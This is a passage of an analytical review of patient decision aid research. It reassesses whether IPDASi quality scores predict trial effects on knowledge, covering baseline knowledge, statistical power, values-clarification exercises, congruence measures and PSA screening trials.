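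Not every set of trials shows such a slope. Gentles and colleagues cite an analysis by Schmid and others that, after a similar correction, found a linear relation between the control group's results and the size of the effect in only 14% of 115 meta-analyses from across medicine.

### Both predictors together

Gentles and colleagues then put the score and baseline knowledge into one regression. Baseline knowledge remained significant (P = 0.018), but the score did not (P = 0.561). Together they accounted for 54% of the variation, hardly more than baseline knowledge alone.

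Their table of trials shows that this is because researchers had mostly tested the high-scoring aids on patients who knew little. More than half the control-group patients knew the answers in each of the four trials of aids that scored below 50, but fewer than 30% did in each of the five trials of aids that scored above 85. The correlation between the score and the log-odds of baseline knowledge is −0.59. Gentles and colleagues do not report this correlation, which was calculated for this report from their table. It counts all 16 trials equally, as do the other recalculated figures below.

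Splitting the trials by baseline knowledge, and then by score, gives these average odds ratios:

| Control patients who knew the answers | Trials of lower-scoring aids | Trials of higher-scoring aids |
|---|---|---|
| 40% or more | 2.1 (four trials, scores 33 to 46) | 2.5 (three trials, scores 75 to 83) |
| Under 40% | 3.6 (four trials, scores 54 to 67) | 4.8 (five trials, scores 88 to 100) |

In both rows the higher-scoring aids did somewhat better, by a factor of about 1.2 in the first and 1.35 in the second. The differences between the rows are larger, with factors of 1.7 and 1.9. We would expect this pattern if baseline knowledge accounted for most of the variation in results and the score accounted for little or none. But nobody tested an aid with a score in the thirties on patients who knew little, or an aid with a score in the nineties on patients who knew a lot, so the regression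 has to extrapolate for those combinations.

The direction of the raw comparison depends on the outcome. High-scoring aids look better on the odds ratio but worse on how many patients knew the probabilities at the end, where the correlation between the score and the log-odds of a correct answer in the aid groups is −0.45. This negative correlation arises because patients who used the high-scoring aids had started further behind, or had faced harder questions, and had not quite caught up. It is not evidence that good presentation confuses people. Including baseline knowledge in the regression removes the conflict. The two outcomes then differ only by a term already in the model, so the coefficient of the score is the same for both.

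That coefficient is more informative than its P value of 0.561, which is a poor guide to its size. Recalculated from the table, the coefficient is 0.003 per point, down from about 0.012 without baseline knowledge. Raising the score from 33 to 100 would therefore multiply the odds ratio by 1.2 (95% interval 0.53 to 2.7), so the best-scoring aids could be anywhere from about half as effective as the worst-scoring ones to nearly three times as effective. The original slope of 0.013 also lies within this interval. The joint regression thus removes the evidence that the score predicts how well aids work, but it does not come close to showing that the score fails to predict this.

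### Two prostate screening trials

Two of the trials tested aids for the same decision, whether to be screened for prostate cancer, and used the same broad type of control material. Schapira and VanRuiswyk tested an illustrated pamphlet that had a probability score of 83, while Gattellari and Ward tested an aid that scored 54. If only the score mattered, the pamphlet should have had the larger effect.

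| | Schapira and VanRuiswyk | Gattellari and Ward |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities score | 83 | 54 |
| Control patients who knew the answers | 47% | 10% |
| Odds ratio expected from the score | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Odds ratio expected from baseline knowledge | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Odds ratio observed | 2.45 | 10.26 |

Baseline knowledge predicts the pamphlet's result almost exactly, and its prediction for the other aid is at least on the correct side. The score ranks the two trials in the wrong order. Still, about 69% of the men who read the pamphlet knew the answers, compared with about 55% of the men with the lower-scoring aid. If the questions in the two trials were equally hard, a clinic that cares about what its patients know when they arrive could reasonably prefer the pamphlet.

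The trials' odds ratios may not be comparable. Gentles and colleagues point out that trials differ in how many answers a question offers, whether it lets patients tick "unsure", and how precise an answer has to be. They had no description of the questions for most of the trials, so they could not adjust for these differences, which can have a large effect on the odds ratio. For example, if an aid raises the share of patients who know a probability from 10% to 55%, and the rest tick "unsure", the odds ratio is 11. If the question instead has four possible answers and the rest must guess, about a quarter of them will be right by luck. The shares of correct answers become 32.5% and 66.3%, and the odds ratio falls to 4.1, even though patients learned just as much from the aid.

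An aid has one probabilities score, but its measured effect depends on which probability the researchers ask about. *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making* (Wong, Asim and colleagues, 2023) includes two trials that asked pregnant women about two risks. The aids raised the share of women who correctly estimated the risk of miscarriage from an invasive test by a factor of 1.19 (interval 1.04 to 1.36). For the risk of Down syndrome, the factor was 1.84 (0.85 to 3.97).

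Question difficulty also makes "baseline knowledge" hard to interpret. Low baseline knowledge could mean that patients had never heard of the risk, or that researchers asked for an exact figure nobody would know without having read it. In the second case, part of the low baseline in trials of high-scoring aids would result from the aids' precision, because researchers tend to ask precise questions about aids that give precise event rates for each option. Adjusting for baseline knowledge could then remove some of the effect the regression is meant to detect. On the other hand, an aid might look effective only because the test repeats its wording. The published figures are not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

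### How much depends on one trial

The trial by Gattellari and Ward has the largest effect, very low baseline knowledge and a middling score. It is therefore strong evidence that baseline knowledge predicts the effect better than the score does. With only 16 trials in the regression, a single trial can change the result.

A partial correlation measures how strongly one predictor is related to the outcome after adjusting for the other. With all 16 trials, it is 0.13 for the score and −0.60 for baseline knowledge. Removing Gattellari and Ward changes these to 0.47 and −0.27. The score is then the better predictor, though still not statistically significant (P is about 0.09), and its slope returns to 0.010, not far below the original 0.013.

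This is no reason to discard the trial. Nothing in the table suggests that it was badly run, and dropping a trial because it contradicts a hypothesis biases the analysis in the hypothesis's favor. Leaving out the other trial with a very low baseline, in which 8% of control patients knew the answers and the aid scored 67, lowers the score's partial correlation to 0.04. But the published result, in which baseline knowledge remains a significant predictor and the score does not, is less solid than its P values suggest. One or two more trials like the one by Gattellari and Ward would strengthen it, but it would not hold up if the same number found that mediocre aids had small effects on patients who knew little.

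### What sixteen trials can detect

Gentles and colleagues interpret their result as tentative support for the probabilities dimension. They describe its significance as borderline, report that it disappears in the joint model, and add that a regression with two predictors needs more trials. They also have reason to expect an effect apart from the regression, because the items come from a review of research on communicating risk and an earlier comparison of trials had favoured numbers over words.

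The warning about sample size is justified. With $n$ trials, a correlation $r$ is significant at the 5% level if

$$\frac{|r|\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

exceeds a critical value, which is 2.14 for 16 trials. This means that $r$ has to reach about 0.50. The observed 0.53 only just clears the bar.

If the true correlation between scores and effects were 0.30, which would still be useful to someone choosing between aids, a set of 16 trials would give a significant result only about one time in five. The chance is about one in two for a true correlation of 0.50, and reaches 80% only at about 0.65. Researchers would need about 85 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30. Low power also makes significant results too large on average. With 16 trials, no correlation below 0.50 is significant, so a true correlation of 0.30 can give a significant result only when chance has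 inflated the estimate. Low power is therefore a reason to distrust both the 0.53 and the later P = 0.561.

In the joint model, the correlation of −0.59 between the two predictors widens the interval around the score's slope by about a quarter, roughly as much as losing a third of the trials would.

Errors of measurement weaken the test further. If the score and the outcome each contain random error, the correlation that researchers can expect to see is

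$$r_{\text{observed}}\approx r_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{\text{reliability of score}\times\text{reliability of outcome}}.$$

Two trained raters reached a reliability of 0.80 for the total IPDASi score, and the probabilities dimension may be about as reliable. For the outcome, I² can stand in as a rough measure of reliability, since it is the share of the variation between trials that chance does not explain. It was 71% for ln(OR). A true correlation of 0.50 would then show up as

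$$0.50\times\sqrt{0.80\times0.71}\approx0.38,$$

and 16 trials would detect it only about three times in ten.

Even this estimate is probably generous, because I² allows for the small number of patients in each trial but counts differences in question difficulty as real variation. The quality of the knowledge tests is also mostly unknown. *Are We Improving?* cites an earlier review of measures in the same 86 trials, which found that few trials gave any details of how well the measures performed.

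When two predictors overlap, a regression tends to favour the one measured with less error, which here is baseline knowledge. In a control group of 100 patients of whom 30 know the answer, sampling error makes up only about 5% of the variation in log-odds between trials, so the reliability of baseline knowledge would be about 0.95, compared with 0.80 for the score. But correcting all three correlations for unreliability, using these values and 0.71 for the effects, raises the score's partial correlation only from 0.13 to about 0.19. Noise in the ratings is therefore a poor explanation for the score's weak result. The small number of trials, and the fact that the best aids went to the patients who knew least, are better explanations.

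### Other reviews

Only one regression of trial effects on an IPDAS or IPDASi score has been found, although another may exist in a thesis or an appendix. Several reviews have come close to doing the same analysis.

In *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries*, Cheng, Bansback and colleagues (2023) had the data to test whether quality scores predict how well decision aids work, but they left the score out of their analysis of why results differed between trials. They reviewed 58 trials, rated the aids from 0 to 16 on the short form of IPDASi, and pooled the effects on knowledge (a standardized difference of 0.32) and decisional conflict (−0.29). The five features they examined were the type of surgery, the use of patient-reported outcome measures, whether patients used the aid alone or with a clinician, whether the aid considered patients' values,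 and whether it had a theoretical framework. Aids that patients used alone had a larger effect on knowledge than aids that clinicians delivered, a difference that checklist items about probabilities or funding would not reveal.

Other reviewers compared kinds of aid without a score. *Are Cancer-Related Decision Aids Effective?* (O'Brien, Whelan and colleagues, 2009) covered 34 trials and, using meta-regression, found few differences between types of aid. *A systematic review and meta analysis of patient decision aids* for socially disadvantaged groups found no evidence on which features worked best. In five of the 12 studies that made the comparison, though, disadvantaged participants gained more than others. That would fit the pattern in Gentles and colleagues' trials if these participants also knew less to begin with.

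Syrowatka, Krömker and colleagues (2016), in *Features of Computer-Based Decision Aids*, compared 26 trials according to features that only an electronic aid can have. Aids that tailored their information to the patient had a smaller effect on knowledge than aids that did not (0.40 against 0.71 standard deviations), but the difference was not statistically significant. Tailoring may not explain the difference, because trials of tailored aids may have differed from the rest in their patients, control groups or questions, as trials of high-scoring aids did.

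Trials also differ in when they test patients' knowledge. Wong and colleagues used the basic IPDAS criteria only to decide which aids to include, so they did not relate effects to quality. But they found that the average gain in knowledge was 0.77 standard deviations in trials that tested women immediately and 0.15 in trials that tested them later. They take this as a sign that the knowledge fades. If developers of high-scoring aids test patients sooner, a regression on the score will attribute the effect of timing to the quality of the aids.

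### What nobody has tested

Gentles and colleagues examined one of ten dimensions and one outcome. Their result is not evidence about the total score, in which the probabilities dimension accounts for a ninth of the points for a treatment aid, or about decisional conflict or values-choice congruence. Probabilities are also the most favourable case for the instrument, since the items and the outcome concern the same thing. The link between, say, the disclosure of funding and a patient's decisional conflict would probably be weaker.

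It would be especially hard to test whether scores predict congruence. In the one trial in Wong and colleagues' review that measured it, 92.7% of women in the comparison group made a choice that matched their values, compared with 94.2% of women given the aid. No aid could have raised the comparison group's rate by more than about seven percentage points, whatever its score, so baseline levels would matter for this outcome too.

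All 17 trials date from 2009 or earlier, and many more have appeared since. The 2024 Cochrane review pooled 25 trials on accurate risk perception, 21 on congruence and 107 on general knowledge. With these trials, the smallest significant correlation would fall from 0.50 to 0.40 for risk perception, and would be 0.43 for congruence and 0.19 for general knowledge. An analysis of the 107 knowledge trials would have nearly a 90% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30, and could adjust for baseline knowledge, the timing of the test and the type of decision together.

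The obstacle is the time needed to rate the aids. A simple leaflet takes each of two raters two hours, so scoring 107 aids would take more than 400 hours, and much longer if many are websites. Someone would also have to obtain the versions used in the trials, and even Gentles and colleagues could not get all 17.

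## Trials of single checklist components: numbers, detail and values exercises

Researchers can test a single checklist item without scoring many aids by randomly assigning patients to two versions of one aid that differ only in that item. The two groups face the same decision, take the same knowledge test and start with about the same knowledge. This removes the differences between trials that made Gentles and colleagues' regression on the probabilities score hard to interpret.

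Some of the evidence on components comes from subgroup comparisons, which are a weaker design. Reviewers sort finished trials by whether the aid had the component, then compare the average effects in the two groups. The component was not randomized, so the comparison has the same weakness as a regression across trials.

### Numbers or words

The usual evidence for putting numbers in decision aids is a subgroup comparison from the 2011 Cochrane review, summarized in *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* (Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues, 2013). Across 14 trials, aids that stated probabilities in numbers did more to give patients realistic expectations than aids that used words. Gentles and colleagues used the same trials in their regression, so the two results are not independent. Both could also be inflated if the trials of aids with exact figures asked patients harder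 questions.

*Evidence-based risk communication* reviews 91 studies that more directly compare ways of presenting risk. Bar graphs and icon arrays (grids of small symbols, some coloured in) improved patients' understanding. The choice of number also affected understanding. If a drug lowers the chance of a stroke from 2% to 1%, the absolute reduction is one percentage point, the relative reduction is 50%, and the number needed to treat is 100, meaning that 100 people must take the drug to prevent one stroke. Absolute reductions led to more accurate answers than relative ones and seemed less likely to sway people towards accepting treatment. Numbers needed to treat reduced understanding.

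IPDASi covers some of this, since its probability items include event rates and framing. But one item gives credit for showing the numbers in more than one way, so a leaflet could in principle gain points by adding the number needed to treat, a format that patients understand poorly.

### Detailed and simpler aids

Several trials have randomized patients to a detailed decision aid or a simpler one. O'Connor and colleagues reviewed 55 trials of decision aids in 2007 and found that patients given more detailed aids scored 4.6 points higher out of 100 on knowledge than those given simpler ones, but did not feel better informed or clearer about their values. *Providing information about options in patient decision aids* later reviewed 21 studies comparing simple with more detailed information and also found a small overall advantage for detail.

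The same review estimates the gain over usual care at 14 points, based on 39 trials. If both figures held for the same patients, a simple aid would provide about two thirds of the gain from a detailed one. This is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different trials.

A detailed aid usually adds several things at once, perhaps probabilities, patients' stories and a values exercise, so these trials cannot show which addition helped. They are more informative about the checklist as a whole. A more detailed aid would normally meet more of the criteria, so patients were in effect randomly assigned to a higher-scoring or lower-scoring aid. Those given the higher-scoring aid probably learned a little more, which is modest support for the score, but from a randomized comparison.

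The main review of the field, Cochrane's *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, no longer pools trials that compare detailed aids with simple ones. The 2017 edition excluded them, and the 2024 edition again compares aids only with usual care.

### Features of computer-based aids

Syrowatka and colleagues looked at five features of computer-based aids besides tailoring, using 18 trials that measured knowledge and 21 that measured decisional conflict. Aids that let users control the content, for instance by opening a glossary or optional detail, raised knowledge by 0.59 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for aids without this feature (P = 0.008). However, only three trials tested aids without content control. Aids with patients' stories reduced decisional conflict less than aids without them (0.17 versus 0.46 standard deviations, P = 0.005). Syrowatka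 and colleagues suspect that stories can give an unbalanced picture or contradict the statistics.

Other results in the same tables are hard to believe. Aids with a navigation feature, such as a menu bar or a search function, reduced decisional conflict by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.42 for the other aids (P = 0.08). A menu bar is unlikely to make patients less sure of their decisions. Syrowatka and colleagues think that researchers with limited journal space may not have mentioned navigation features when their aids had more impressive ones to describe. If so, the comparison grouped the trials by what the papers reported about the aids.

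The two tables give P values for 55 comparisons, including subtypes of features, and six are below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about three. Syrowatka and colleagues call their results hypothesis-generating, which seems right. They found almost no difference between aids with and without a values exercise, and both kinds reduced decisional conflict by 0.36 standard deviations. But these exercises are meant to bring the choice into line with the patient's values, and Syrowatka and colleagues did not analyse that outcome.

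### How a values exercise works

*Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021), the IPDAS Collaboration's review of the subject, distinguishes implicit from explicit methods of helping patients work out what matters to them. With an implicit method, the aid describes the options vividly enough for patients to imagine the physical, emotional and social effects, or simply encourages them to think about what matters, without requiring any activity. Explicit methods involve an activity such as filling in a worksheet, using an interactive website or having a structured conversation.

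The four values items in IPDASi cover descriptions of what the options are like and a prompt to think about which features matter most. These are all implicit methods by Witteman and colleagues' definition, so an aid can get full marks for values without including a values exercise.

Explicit exercises vary widely. In the simplest, patients read a list of pros and cons and mark the ones that matter to them. In others, they rate the importance of each feature on a numerical scale. Ranking the features, or dividing a fixed number of points among them, forces patients to put one feature above another. In a time trade-off, they state how many years of life they would give up to avoid a particular state of health.

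In conjoint analysis, patients instead compare several pairs of invented treatments. One treatment might have severe side effects and a near-certain cure, and the other mild side effects and a doubtful cure. A statistical model then estimates how much weight each patient gives to each feature. The adaptive version uses a patient's earlier answers to pick pairs that the patient should find hard to choose between.

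Decision analysis adds a further step, which is to calculate how well each option fits the patient's answers. In its simplest form, the fit of option $j$ is

$$V_j=\sum_k w_k x_{jk},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight the patient gives to feature $k$ and $x_{jk}$ is how well the option does on that feature, from 0 to 1. Take the patient with a torn knee cartilage who must choose between surgery and physiotherapy. Suppose she rates three features out of 10, and the aid divides each rating by their sum to get the weights:

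| Feature | Her rating | Weight | Surgery | Physiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding an operation | 10 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Quick relief from pain | 6 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Few appointments | 4 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **Fit** | | | **0.42** | **0.69** |

The aid would show her that physiotherapy fits her answers better. With a plain rating scale, she would see only her three numbers and have to work out for herself which option fits them.

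Another weakness of rating scales is that people can give every feature the top rating. If she gave all three features a 10, the weights would be equal and both options would have a fit of 0.57, so the exercise wouldn't help her choose. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* reports a survey of about 800 family practice patients in which the median rating was 10 out of 10 both for living as long as possible and for being comfortable with as little suffering as possible. These aims often conflict at the end of life, yet the two ratings were only weakly correlated. Some ratings were also barely related to the treatment patients said they would want.

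### Which exercises change choices

Witteman and colleagues' review covers 43 trials of explicit values exercises, from 33 articles. The control groups had an implicit method or none, which the reviewers treat as equivalent because nearly every decision aid sets out benefits and harms in some organized way. The share of people who chose against their stated values was 4 percentage points lower with an exercise (interval 2 to 6) in the trials that could be pooled for this outcome, so about one more person in every 25 chose in line with their values. Exercises also reduced decisional conflict by 0.20 standard deviations (0.11 to 0.29).

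Within that average, decision analysis did better on values-choice congruence than the other methods (P = 0.01). This is another subgroup comparison, but in some experiments the same researchers randomized people to different exercises. Witteman, Julien and colleagues (2020), in *What Helps People Make Values-Congruent Medical Decisions?*, tested 11 strategies in six online experiments with nearly 6,700 Americans.

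The last and largest of the six illustrates the method. The 2,033 participants first said whether they would rather die or live with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which stool passes into a bag. They then imagined having colon cancer and read about two treatments that differed only in that one carried a 4% chance of a colostomy and the other an additional 4% chance of death. Anyone who prefers a colostomy to death should pick the first treatment, so the researchers could identify a mismatch between preference and choice without a complicated model.

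In the control group, 22% picked the treatment that contradicted the preference they had stated shortly before, even though participants had only one difference to consider. A standard values exercise made no difference, with 23% mismatched. Two partly interactive exercises lowered the figure to 17–18%, and the most interactive one to 14%.

Across the six experiments, lists of pros and cons and rating scales reduced decisional conflict but did not increase the share of choices that matched people's values. Strategies that used a model to show people which option fitted their values increased that share and also reduced decisional conflict in the experiments that measured it. A patient can therefore feel surer after using a rating scale without making a choice that fits her values any better. Witteman and colleagues conclude that decisional conflict is not an adequate substitute for measuring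 whether choices match values.

These results are less certain than they look, partly because the decision was imaginary. Witteman and colleagues acknowledge in their later review that hypothetical decisions heavily influenced the main findings. Only about half of the 43 trials involved people who faced the decision or soon would, although the pooled results did not differ between real and hypothetical decisions. A trial of decision analysis with parents deciding on a flu vaccine for their children found no effect on congruence.

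Decision analysis may also have an unfair advantage, because the exercise tells people which option matches their ratings and the researchers then count how many chose a matching option. Witteman and colleagues note that some participants may simply have followed the display. This measure is slightly less circular than giving an aid points for a successful trial, because people can ignore the suggestion, and following good advice is one way of choosing well. But if the list of features leaves out what a patient cares about most, she could match the model's suggestion and still get the wrong treatment.

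In August 2026, van Til, Peay and colleagues described the evidence on effectiveness as sparse and mixed in *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification*. They found 50 studies of exercises that produce numerical preferences, but only 13 compared groups. Seven studies compared decisional conflict between an exercise and a control, and three found that the exercise reduced it. Van Til and colleagues could not conclude, as the 2021 review had, that exercises are more likely to improve congruence if they give users more personalized information about their preferences.

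Van Til and colleagues found the evidence insufficient. They did not pool the results or grade the quality of the studies, and they excluded exercises without numbers. They also describe the experiment in which ratings did better with a display of the best-fitting option than without one. The disagreement is largely about how much to infer from one group's experiments on one imaginary decision. These experiments are good evidence that showing people the best-fitting option can change their choices, but weaker evidence that it would do so in a clinic, where patients also listen to doctors and relatives.

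### A later trial with conjoint analysis

A Dutch experiment had a similar result for congruence, but its measure is questionable. In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) asked 282 people with a history of other cancers to imagine having early lung cancer. They could choose surgery or precisely targeted radiotherapy, which had about equal chances of survival. All read the same basic aid. One group then ranked six features of treatment, another compared 12 pairs of invented treatments in an adaptive conjoint analysis, and the third did neither. The software showed the conjoint group which features mattered most to them, but not which treatment suited them.

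The exercises did not reduce decisional conflict. Average scores were 20.2 without an exercise, 20.7 with ranking and 24.6 with conjoint analysis, and the differences could be due to chance (P = 0.09). All three averages are below 25, the level associated with following through on a decision, so there was little room for improvement. People who considered themselves good with numbers reported more conflict with the conjoint exercise than with no exercise, while people less confident with numbers reported less conflict with it.

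Congruence did improve, with the odds of a match about 2.4 times as high after the conjoint exercise as without an exercise, and about 1.9 times as high as after ranking. The article prints these odds ratios as 0.42 and 0.52, which would normally mean that the conjoint group did worse, but its text says that this group did better. The printed ratios presumably compare the other groups with the conjoint group, so they are inverted here.

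The larger problem is that Yılmaz and colleagues measured values differently in the conjoint group than in the ranking and control groups. They added the outcome after collecting the data. For the ranking and control groups, they took the feature that people ranked first (or second, if survival came first) and worked out which treatment it favoured. For the conjoint group, they used the feature with the highest weight, estimated from choices between whole treatments. Those choices resemble the final question about treatment more closely than a ranking does, so that group's answers might agree better even if the exercise had not helped anyone decide. Yılmaz and colleagues advise caution because the measure is a proxy. A fairer test would use the same measure of values in all three groups.

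### Measuring the match between values and choice

There is no standard way to calculate congruence. Sepucha and colleagues found that 13 of the 86 trials in the 2011 Cochrane review had measured it, using several different methods. Suppose the woman with the torn cartilage knows the facts, feels clear about her values, says she wants surgery and has it, despite the ratings in the table above. Whether her choice counts as a good one depends on the method:

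| Method | What researchers check | Her result |
|---|---|---|
| Composite measure, as six trials used it | Does she know enough, feel clear about her values and have a definite intention? | Success |
| Stated preference | Did she get the treatment she said she wanted? | Match |
| Fit model | Did she choose the option that best fits her ratings? | Mismatch |
| Regression | Do patients' values explain their choices across the whole group? | None for an individual |

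The methods give different results because they measure different things as "values." A patient who prefers surgery has already judged the options, and her preference will match her treatment even if the surgeon talked her into it. Rating each feature of the options separately provides a more independent check, but only if the list of features is complete and patients can say how much each one matters. The timing of measurement is also disputed, because patients who state their values after choosing may adjust them to fit the choice, which would make any decision look consistent with their values.

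In a regression, researchers use patients' ratings to predict their choices:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a+\sum_k b_k v_k,$$

where $p$ is the chance that a patient chooses surgery, $v_k$ is the patient's rating of feature $k$ and the $b_k$ are weights estimated from the data. If values explain choices better in the group with the aid, the aid seems to have helped. But the constant $a$ absorbs any push that affects everyone equally. If every surgeon in a hospital favours operating, more patients will have surgery, and the model may still find that values explain who does.

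Sepucha and colleagues report that the 2011 Cochrane review found 1.3 times as many informed, values-based choices when aids included explicit values clarification (interval 1.1 to 1.5, eight trials). Six of the eight trials used the composite measure, and Sepucha and colleagues warn that the result may only repeat, in combined form, the finding that aids improve knowledge and reduce decisional conflict.

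Even a composite that includes a real check of the match can rise without any improvement in the match. Suppose 80% of patients choose what fits their values whether or not they have an aid, and the aid raises the share who pass the knowledge test from 40% to 70%. If knowledge and fit are unrelated, the share with an informed and matching choice goes from 32% to 56%, a risk ratio of

$$\frac{0.70\times0.80}{0.40\times0.80}=1.75.$$

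This is also the pooled figure for informed, values-congruent choices in the 2024 edition of the Cochrane review. The example shows that a large risk ratio on this outcome can occur without any improvement in how well choices match values, though it does not show that knowledge alone produced Cochrane's result. The 4-point difference in Witteman and colleagues' review may be a better guide to what values exercises add, since both groups in those trials usually had the same information.

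Few trials measure congruence in any form. O'Connor and colleagues found in 2007 that three of 55 trials did, and the 2024 Cochrane review could pool only 21 of 209. Trials also report little evidence that their measures are reliable or valid. *Are We Improving?* examined 49 more recent trials from the Cochrane reviews and found 12 measures of congruence. Across all measures of decision making, the trial reports gave reliability data for 23% and validity data for 6%. Some of the missing data may be in earlier publications, which the reviewers did not check, but the reports gave even less information about new measures than about established ones.

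Differences in how trials measure congruence make it much harder to test whether checklist scores predict it. If one trial records whether patients feel clear about their values and another records whether they picked the option that best fit those values, the results could differ even if the aids were equally good.

### Adding the items up

Experiments support the use of clear figures and graphs and, to a lesser extent, more detailed information. They also offer some support for exercises that show patients which option fits their values, but these earn no extra points on IPDASi. An aid that already gets a 4 for asking patients to think about what matters to them would score no higher with a full decision analysis. Reporting a reading level can add 11 points. Reported reading levels, funding statements and update policies all count towards the total, but none of these reviews tested their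 effect on patients' decisions.

The total becomes a weaker predictor as a result. Suppose the nine dimensions for a treatment aid vary equally and independently, and only $m$ of them affect patients, all by the same amount. Even with perfect measurement and no other influences on the results, the correlation between the total score and the effect of the aid is

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{m}{9}}.$$

If only two dimensions matter and together they predict the effect perfectly, the total score's correlation with the effect is 0.47. In practice, much else influences a trial's result. If the two dimensions together had a correlation of 0.50 with trial effects, the total score's correlation would be about 0.24. Researchers would need about 140 trials for an 80% chance of detecting it, more than the 107 that Cochrane could pool for knowledge. A regression on the total score could therefore easily find no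 association even if some of the items work.

A summed score also cannot represent components that work only in combination. In the trial with parents, the values exercise increased intentions to vaccinate when the researchers combined it with good risk communication. Higher intentions do not necessarily mean better decisions, but the result suggests that the effect of an exercise can depend on how the aid presents the risks. A patient who weighs side effects carefully but badly misjudges how common they are may not benefit from the exercise.

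However, the dimensions are probably not independent, because a team with money and experience is likely to do well on most of them. If every pair of dimensions had a correlation of 0.3, the total's correlation with the effect in the first example would rise from 0.47 to 0.76. A statement of funding would then help to predict which aids work, because careful teams include one, even though the statement wouldn't help any patient to decide. A hospital could use that prediction to choose between existing aids, but the prediction would get worse once less careful teams added the statement for the points.

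## What scores miss in the consultation: prostate screening and Mayo Clinic aids

Experiments on single components mostly show what happens when people read an aid. In ordinary care, a man may never open the envelope containing the leaflet, or his doctor may use it to defend a test he or she had already decided to order. Either can change a trial's result without changing the leaflet's score. Trials of PSA screening aids and recordings of consultations in Mayo Clinic trials give some idea of how much this matters.

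### Nineteen trials on one decision

Decision aids are easier to compare when they address the same decision. In *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice*, Riikonen, Guyatt and colleagues pooled 19 trials with 12,781 men. They obtained 12 of the aids and scored each on ten criteria adapted from the screening version of IPDASi, giving one point for every criterion met. The scores ranged from 2 to 10 and averaged 5.6. Eleven of the 12 aids covered the effect of screening on deaths and ten covered the harms of the extra treatment, so those criteria did little to separate the aids. The criteria about the test itself separated them more, since only four aids gave the chance of a true negative result and only two gave the chance of finding a cancer with and without screening.

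| Outcome | Effect of aids against usual care | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge within a month (0–100) | 16.3 points higher (3.5 to 28.9) | low |
| Knowledge later (0–100) | 5.5 points higher (−0.5 to 11.5) | low |
| Decisional conflict (0–100) | 4.2 points lower (1.3 to 7.1) | moderate |
| Discussed screening with a doctor | 1.12 times as many men (0.90 to 1.39) | low |
| Had the test | 0.95 times as many men (0.88 to 1.03) | low |

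Men learned something from the aids, though perhaps not for long, and felt slightly less conflicted. The aids had no clear effect on whether men talked to a doctor or had the test. Riikonen and colleagues conclude that the trials give clinicians no compelling reason to use the existing aids for shared decisions. They add that newer aids might do better, because all but two of the trials began recruiting before the large studies of PSA screening had reported their results, when the aids had little solid evidence to include.

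Rates of testing and discussion differed far more between trials than between the groups within each trial. In the usual-care groups, 5% to 94% of men had the screening test, and 8% to 97% discussed it with a doctor. The median share tested was 49% both with and without an aid. Some of this range comes from how researchers measured the outcomes. In one trial, 72% of the men who received an aid said they had discussed the test with a doctor, but medical charts recorded a discussion for 18%.

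Riikonen and colleagues did not test whether higher-scoring aids had larger effects. Their meta-regressions covered only three possible sources of bias, such as missing data, and none explained the differences between trials. A regression on the scores might have been inconclusive anyway, because with 12 trials a correlation has to reach 0.58 to be statistically significant, and the main knowledge result rests on only eight trials.

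### Four trials from the ends of the scale

Two aids that scored 2 and two that scored 9 and 10 show how hard it is to infer a trend from individual trials.

Landrey and colleagues wanted an aid that was cheap and easy to read, so in *Shared decision making in prostate-specific antigen testing* (2012) they mailed a flyer to men due for a check-up at two Colorado clinics. The flyer scored 2. *Informed decision making about prostate cancer testing in predominantly immigrant black men* (Lepore, Wolf and colleagues, 2012) tested another aid that scored 2, in a trial of 490 men. About half received a booklet and tailored telephone education, and the control group received information about food instead.

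At the other end, Taylor and colleagues compared about 1,250 men given a booklet or a website with a score of 9 with about 630 men in usual care. The American College of Physicians summarized the results in *Decision aids increased knowledge about prostate cancer but didn't affect screening rates* (I.M. Matters, 2013). The only aid that met all ten criteria was Prosdex, a British website with video clips and a tool for weighing the arguments. *Supporting Informed Decision Making for Prostate Specific Antigen (PSA) Testing* (Evans, Joseph-Williams and colleagues, 2010) reports a test of Prosdex with men in South Wales. The table gives the gains in knowledge, rescaled to 0–100.

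| Trial | Score | What the men received | Gain in knowledge over the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landrey | 2 | Flyer by post | 4 points, possibly chance (P = 0.60) |
| Lepore | 2 | Telephone education and booklet | Statistically significant |
| Taylor | 9 | Booklet or website | 13 points after 1 month, 8 after 13 months |
| Evans | 10 | Website, viewed mostly at home | 11 points at once, 4 after 6 months |

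Without the telephone trial, the table would suggest that higher scores go with more learning. Lepore and colleagues found that men in the education group also had less decisional conflict and were more likely to talk to their doctor. Much of what these men received was a conversation with someone who could adapt the information to them, which scoring a booklet against ten criteria does not capture.

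The flyer's poor result may not be due to its content either. The men received it a week or two before their appointment, and researchers surveyed them afterwards, whereas the men in Wales went straight from the website to the questions. The men in Wales were also unusual, since only 16% of those invited agreed to take part and nearly half had a degree. The knowledge tests differed too. The flyer's had five questions, Taylor's trial used 18 true-or-false items, and the Welsh trial used 12, with men losing a point for each wrong answer. Four trials picked from the ends of a scale could not establish a trend even if all four were consistent with one.

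The Welsh trial also shows how a study can affect the behaviour it measures. Evans and colleagues had two control groups, only one of which received the first questionnaire. Six months later, 8.9% of the men in that group (11 men) had had a PSA test, compared with 1.6% of the other control group (2 men) and 3.1% of the men assigned to Prosdex (4 men). Prosdex therefore seemed to lower the number of tests compared with the first control group and raise it slightly compared with the second, although the numbers are small.

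### The same content, used differently

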